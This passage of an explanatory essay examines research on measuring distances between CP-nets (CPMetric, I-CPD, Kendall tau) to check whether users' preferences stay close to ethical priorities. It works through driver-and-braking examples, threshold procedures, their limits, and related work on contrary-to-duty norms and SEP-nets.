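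Other results from Liu and colleagues are more encouraging for the researchers' idea. Training on several collections improved almost every method on new ones and reduced the need for exact distances. With only 100 labelled pairs from a new collection, networks first trained on other collections had a typical error 42.9% lower than networks trained from scratch. With 2,000 pairs, the reduction was 6.2%. If CP-nets behave similarly, a few hundred exact distances might be enough to adapt CPMetric to larger CP-nets. At 33 seconds each, computing 500 distances for nets with nine features would take under five hours.

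But reusing CPMetric in this way would require changing its design. The researchers trained a separate network for each number of features, and the input size depends on that number, so a network built for seven features cannot accept a CP-net with eight.

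## What a small distance does and does not say about alignment

A ranking of all outcomes determines what a user would choose from any set of options. At p = 0.5, the exact distance is the share of ranked pairs whose order differs between the user's preferences and the ethical priorities, where a pair ranked in only one of them counts as half. If the distance is 0.05 and the user repeatedly chooses between two random outcomes, they will choose the one ranked lower in the ethical priorities at most one time in twenty.

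Demanding identical rankings would exclude almost everyone, including people whose differences are harmless. With a distance, a designer can let users follow their own tastes until the gap becomes too large.

That is a good argument for measuring distance, but the group sometimes claims more than the argument supports. The group's book chapter *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems* proposes measuring distance "in order to ensure" that a system's decisions align with ethical priorities. A low rate of disagreement can't ensure this, because a system does not face random pairs of outcomes. It usually acts on the user's top choice, and the disagreement may involve that very choice.

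### The two-threshold procedure

Rossi and Mattei summarise how a system would use the distance:

1. Measure the distance between the user's CP-net and the ethical CP-net.
2. If it is below a first threshold, follow the user's preferences.
3. Otherwise, go down the user's ranking until a decision is close enough to the ethical priorities, as set by a second threshold.

If the first threshold is 0.2, the driver who prefers fast to slow and not braking to braking is too far from the ethical net, at a distance of 0.5, so the system starts going down the driver's ranking. It rejects "fast, not braking" and reaches "fast, braking" and "slow, not braking", which the driver's net leaves unranked. In the ethical order, "fast, braking" is the best outcome and "slow, not braking" is the worst. The system therefore needs a rule for which to try first, or a second threshold strict enough to exclude "slow,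 not braking". Rossi and Mattei do not say in their summary how to measure the distance between two decisions, so it is hard to tell how strict that threshold would be.

Step 2 compares one distance with a fixed threshold, so it needs accurate estimates, which CPMetric provides better than I-CPD. I-CPD is better at judging which of two distances is smaller. Loreggia and colleagues describe a system that uses this kind of comparison to decide whether a course of action is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical constraints. The comparison can't replace a threshold, because an action can be closer to the constraints than to the preferences and still violate the constraints.

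Loreggia and colleagues conclude from their 2018 work that the quality of a decision, judged by the user's preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the system conforms to ethical principles. The proceedings version of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* is a single page, and its abstract gives neither the thresholds nor the measure of quality. The conclusion depends heavily on both. With a loose first threshold, most users get what they wanted, so average quality hardly falls, but few decisions become more ethical. The conclusion also can't hold for every user. If someone's statements are all the reverse of the ethical ones, their favourite outcome is the ethical net's worst, and any acceptable decision will be much worse by their own preferences.

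### Close preferences can still lead to a bad decision

Two drivers might each disagree with the ethical net about one thing. The first prefers not to brake for animals. The second brakes for them but prefers slow to fast, while the ethical net ranks fast above slow. With two independent features, both drivers are exactly 0.5 from the ethical net, because KTD counts every reversed pair equally, whether it concerns an animal's life or a few minutes' delay. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would treat both drivers' preferences as unacceptable, even though the second driver's are harmless.

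A designer could make braking count for more by adding a dependency. Suppose that the ethical net still prefers braking, but now says that a driver who won't brake should at least go slowly. Speed now depends on braking, and the ethical order becomes

fast, braking → slow, braking → slow, not braking → fast, not braking

The fast driver who doesn't brake is now 0.75 away, and the slow driver who brakes is 0.25 away. This works well here because the extra condition is a sensible moral rule. If no such rule existed, the designer would have to write a false statement into the ethical net just to change the weights.

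O-CPD is another way to do this. If the designer puts braking first in the ordering of features, the driver who won't brake is at a distance of 2/3 and the slow driver at 1/3. CPMetric could also learn a weighted distance, since nothing in its design ties it to KTD. Someone would then have to decide how much each kind of disagreement matters, a decision that isn't needed when pairs are simply counted.

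The second example has seven independent features. A user agrees with the ethical net on six of them but prefers not to brake. I-CPD weights every row equally, so the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, the system follows the user's preferences and does not brake, although the ethical priorities are supposed to take precedence in such conflicts.

The exact distance does better in this case. The two orders reverse 64 pairs, 1,330 pairs are ranked by only one order, and both orders rank another 1,330 the same way. At p = 0.5, the distance is (64 + 665)/2,724, or about 0.27, which is above the threshold. For n independent features, the general formula is

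3ⁿ⁻¹ / (4 × 3ⁿ⁻¹ − 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹).

KTD here never falls below 0.25, however many features there are, while I-CPD is 1/n and shrinks towards zero as features are added. An accurate estimate of KTD would therefore flag some users whom I-CPD misses. It is unclear whether CPMetric is accurate enough on nets like these, because its random training data contained hardly any nets with independent features.

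Stricter thresholds help in such cases, but they don't solve the problem in general. Suppose the seven features depend on one another so heavily that the ethical net ranks all 128 outcomes in a single chain, and braking depends on the other six features. The preference table for braking then has 64 rows. Suppose also that the user's net differs only in the row where the other six features have the values that both nets rank highest. That row determines which outcome comes first, so the ethical net ranks an outcome with braking first and the user's net ranks one without it first. Yet the two orders reverse only one pair, and the ethical order ranks one other pair that the user's order leaves unranked. The exact distance is 1.5/8,128, or less than 0.0002.

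A simple remedy is to check the decision every time, even when the two nets are close. The system can quickly find the user's best outcome in an acyclic CP-net and apply the second threshold to it. The distance between the nets would still be a useful summary of how often a user is likely to run into the ethical limits, but the system would no longer use it to decide whether to check.

Hard constraints, which rule out some outcomes altogether, are another option. In the example with seven independent features, a constraint against not braking would leave the user with the ethical net's first choice and still satisfy their other six preferences. Rossi and Venable had worked on combining constraints with CP-nets long before CPMetric. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006), which they co-wrote, showed that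 hard constraints are sufficient to model the best outcomes of a CP-net. The drawback is that hard constraints are rigid. An absolute rule to brake for animals would need an exception for busy roads, where braking sharply could cause a crash.

### What the ethical net leaves out

Even a well-chosen distance can mislead if either of the CP-nets it compares is inaccurate. Loreggia and colleagues tested KTD, I-CPD and CPMetric only on random CP-nets. Random nets are reasonable for testing speed and accuracy, but they can't show whether a small distance goes with decisions that people find acceptable. To test that, researchers could write CP-nets for real users and a real code of conduct, then ask people to judge the resulting decisions without seeing the distances.

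CP-nets also can't express every ordering, such as one that always puts animals ahead of speed. Rossi and Mattei ask whether more expressive logics could replace CP-nets, and Loreggia and colleagues name two formalisms as future directions:

- LP-trees, or lexicographic preference trees, also rank the features by importance, so they could put animals ahead of speed. The group cites a 2018 paper by Li and Kazimipour with an efficient algorithm for the distance between LP-trees. A learned estimate may therefore be unnecessary for them.
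- PCP-nets add probabilities to CP-nets. They can represent uncertainty about one person's preferences or differences among several people, which could help when a community disagrees about its ethical priorities.

Context is a further gap, which Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge. A CP-net models one domain and doesn't specify when to switch to another. A speed that suits a motorway is too fast for a school street, and an ambulance driver may have good reasons to break rules that apply to other drivers. A designer could add the type of road as a feature, but the net would then need a preference between motorways and school streets, which the driver doesn't choose between when deciding how fast to go.

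Someone also has to choose the ethical net. Rossi and Mattei point out that ethical principles vary between cultures and change over time, and they ask how a system already in use could adapt. They also question whether human values suit machines, which have abilities that people lack but no guilt or empathy to support ethical behaviour. They propose a wide discussion that includes other disciplines, policy makers, civil society groups and the people affected. This is sensible, but it leaves open what a designer should do if the discussion ends in disagreement. The same people would also have to agree on the thresholds, because moving a threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 can change which users' preferences the system follows.

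### Explaining a learned distance

In 2017, the group worried that a system trained on moral examples might be unable to explain its judgements. CPMetric has part of this problem. If a system using KTD rejects a user's preferences, it can list the pairs of outcomes that the two nets rank differently. One using I-CPD can list the rows that differ and the weight of each. CPMetric produces only a number. The user can still read both nets and find the differences, but can't see why CPMetric gave a distance of 0.27 rather than 0.15.

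The group's answer is to combine learned and symbolic methods. Rossi and Loreggia take their model from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking, in which System 1 is fast, intuitive and sometimes wrong, and System 2 is slow and logical. In their machine version, System 1 uses machine learning and System 2 uses explicit rules. System 2 makes every decision at first, and its solutions become training examples for System 1, which gradually takes over the decisions it can handle. In people, System 2 also monitors the ethics of System 1. Rossi and Loreggia suggest a machine might similarly learn preferences from data but reason about ethics with logic.

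CPMetric fits this design in one respect, because a slow, exact method supplies the training examples for a fast one. An extension could use CPMetric for clear cases and compute the exact distance when the estimate falls near the threshold. The system could then also explain its decisions in the difficult cases. But the exact calculation is impractical for large nets, which is where CPMetric is most useful.

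Rossi and Loreggia present the architecture as a set of questions, such as whether a machine with enough memory and computing power would need a System 2. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* describes the architecture as ongoing work and reports no test of it.

### Learning from people

*Metric Learning for Value Alignment* also says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously applied neural networks to learning and measuring preferences for value alignment. This claim is too broad, because in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had already trained a neural network on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour. The network learned to predict which behaviour people preferred, and the system used those predictions as its reward. The researchers presented this as a way to give systems goals that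 are hard to write down, and cited concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

CPMetric, by contrast, starts from finished CP-nets, so it doesn't learn anyone's preferences. The preprint on the network makes a narrower and more plausible claim, that CPMetric was the first attempt to use neural networks to approximate a distance between structured, graphical representations of preferences.

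In later work on CP-nets and ethics, Loreggia and Rossi considered what someone ought to do after breaking a rule. For example, a driver who won't brake should at least go slowly. Logicians call such requirements contrary-to-duty obligations. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) shows how to translate a set of norms from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, into a CP-net without losing their meaning. In *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) extended this work to a more general kind of CP-net. They treat situations in which people follow more of the rules as better, all else equal. Translating norms this way could turn an existing code of rules into an ethical net, so designers would not have to write one from scratch.

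*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi, summarises a study of when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. The researchers asked 407 people about 25 situations in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable, and estimated how it would affect the people involved and what would happen if everyone could do the same. Approval varied by degrees across situations, so a simple rule such as "never cut in" did not fit the answers.

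The researchers modelled these judgements by extending CP-nets with two new kinds of variable. Scenario variables describe the situation without expressing a preference about it, and evaluation variables hold estimates of the consequences. The extended model, called a SEP-net, predicted people's judgements better than standard machine learning methods.

This study answers two of the objections to the earlier work, since SEP-nets represent context and the data come from real people. In the driver example, the type of road could be a scenario variable, so the net would no longer need a preference about it. But the study tested predictions of judgements, not distances between nets, so it doesn't show whether a small distance is a good sign of alignment. A model that predicts what most people accept may also reproduce their mistakes.

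CPMetric seems to have had little influence. *List of Publications by Year* (2024), from the citation index Exaly, shows four citations of the 2020 CPMetric publication as of February 2024. Such indexes can miss citations, but a widely used method would probably have more. The idea of a distance between CP-nets has had some further use, for example in Alkhiri and Mouhoub's work on nets with constraints.

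### Other views of alignment

The philosopher Martin Peterson also uses distance, but between situations. In *The Value Alignment Problem* (2019), he represents moral principles as regions in a geometric space, where similar choices lie close together. A system would apply the principle whose typical cases most resemble the case at hand. The moral judgement is about the specific case being decided, so agreement about hundreds of unrelated outcomes can't hide a serious conflict about one. The difficulty is deciding which similarities matter morally, much as Loreggia and colleagues have to decide which features to include in the ethical net.

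Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, makes a more basic criticism, which is of the common assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values and that a system aligned with preferences is therefore aligned with values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that the preference-based approach dominates the field despite serious technical and philosophical problems. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate them.

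Loreggia and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they keep ethical priorities separate from the user's preferences and give the priorities precedence. The people who negotiate the standards could supply the ethical net, but they would still have to express each standard as a ranking of outcomes described in advance. For an assistant that should be honest, "honest" and "dishonest" could be two values of a feature, and the ethical net could easily rank the first above the second. Someone or something would still have to judge which of the assistant's possible answers are honest, and the distance between two CP-nets doesn't help with that.
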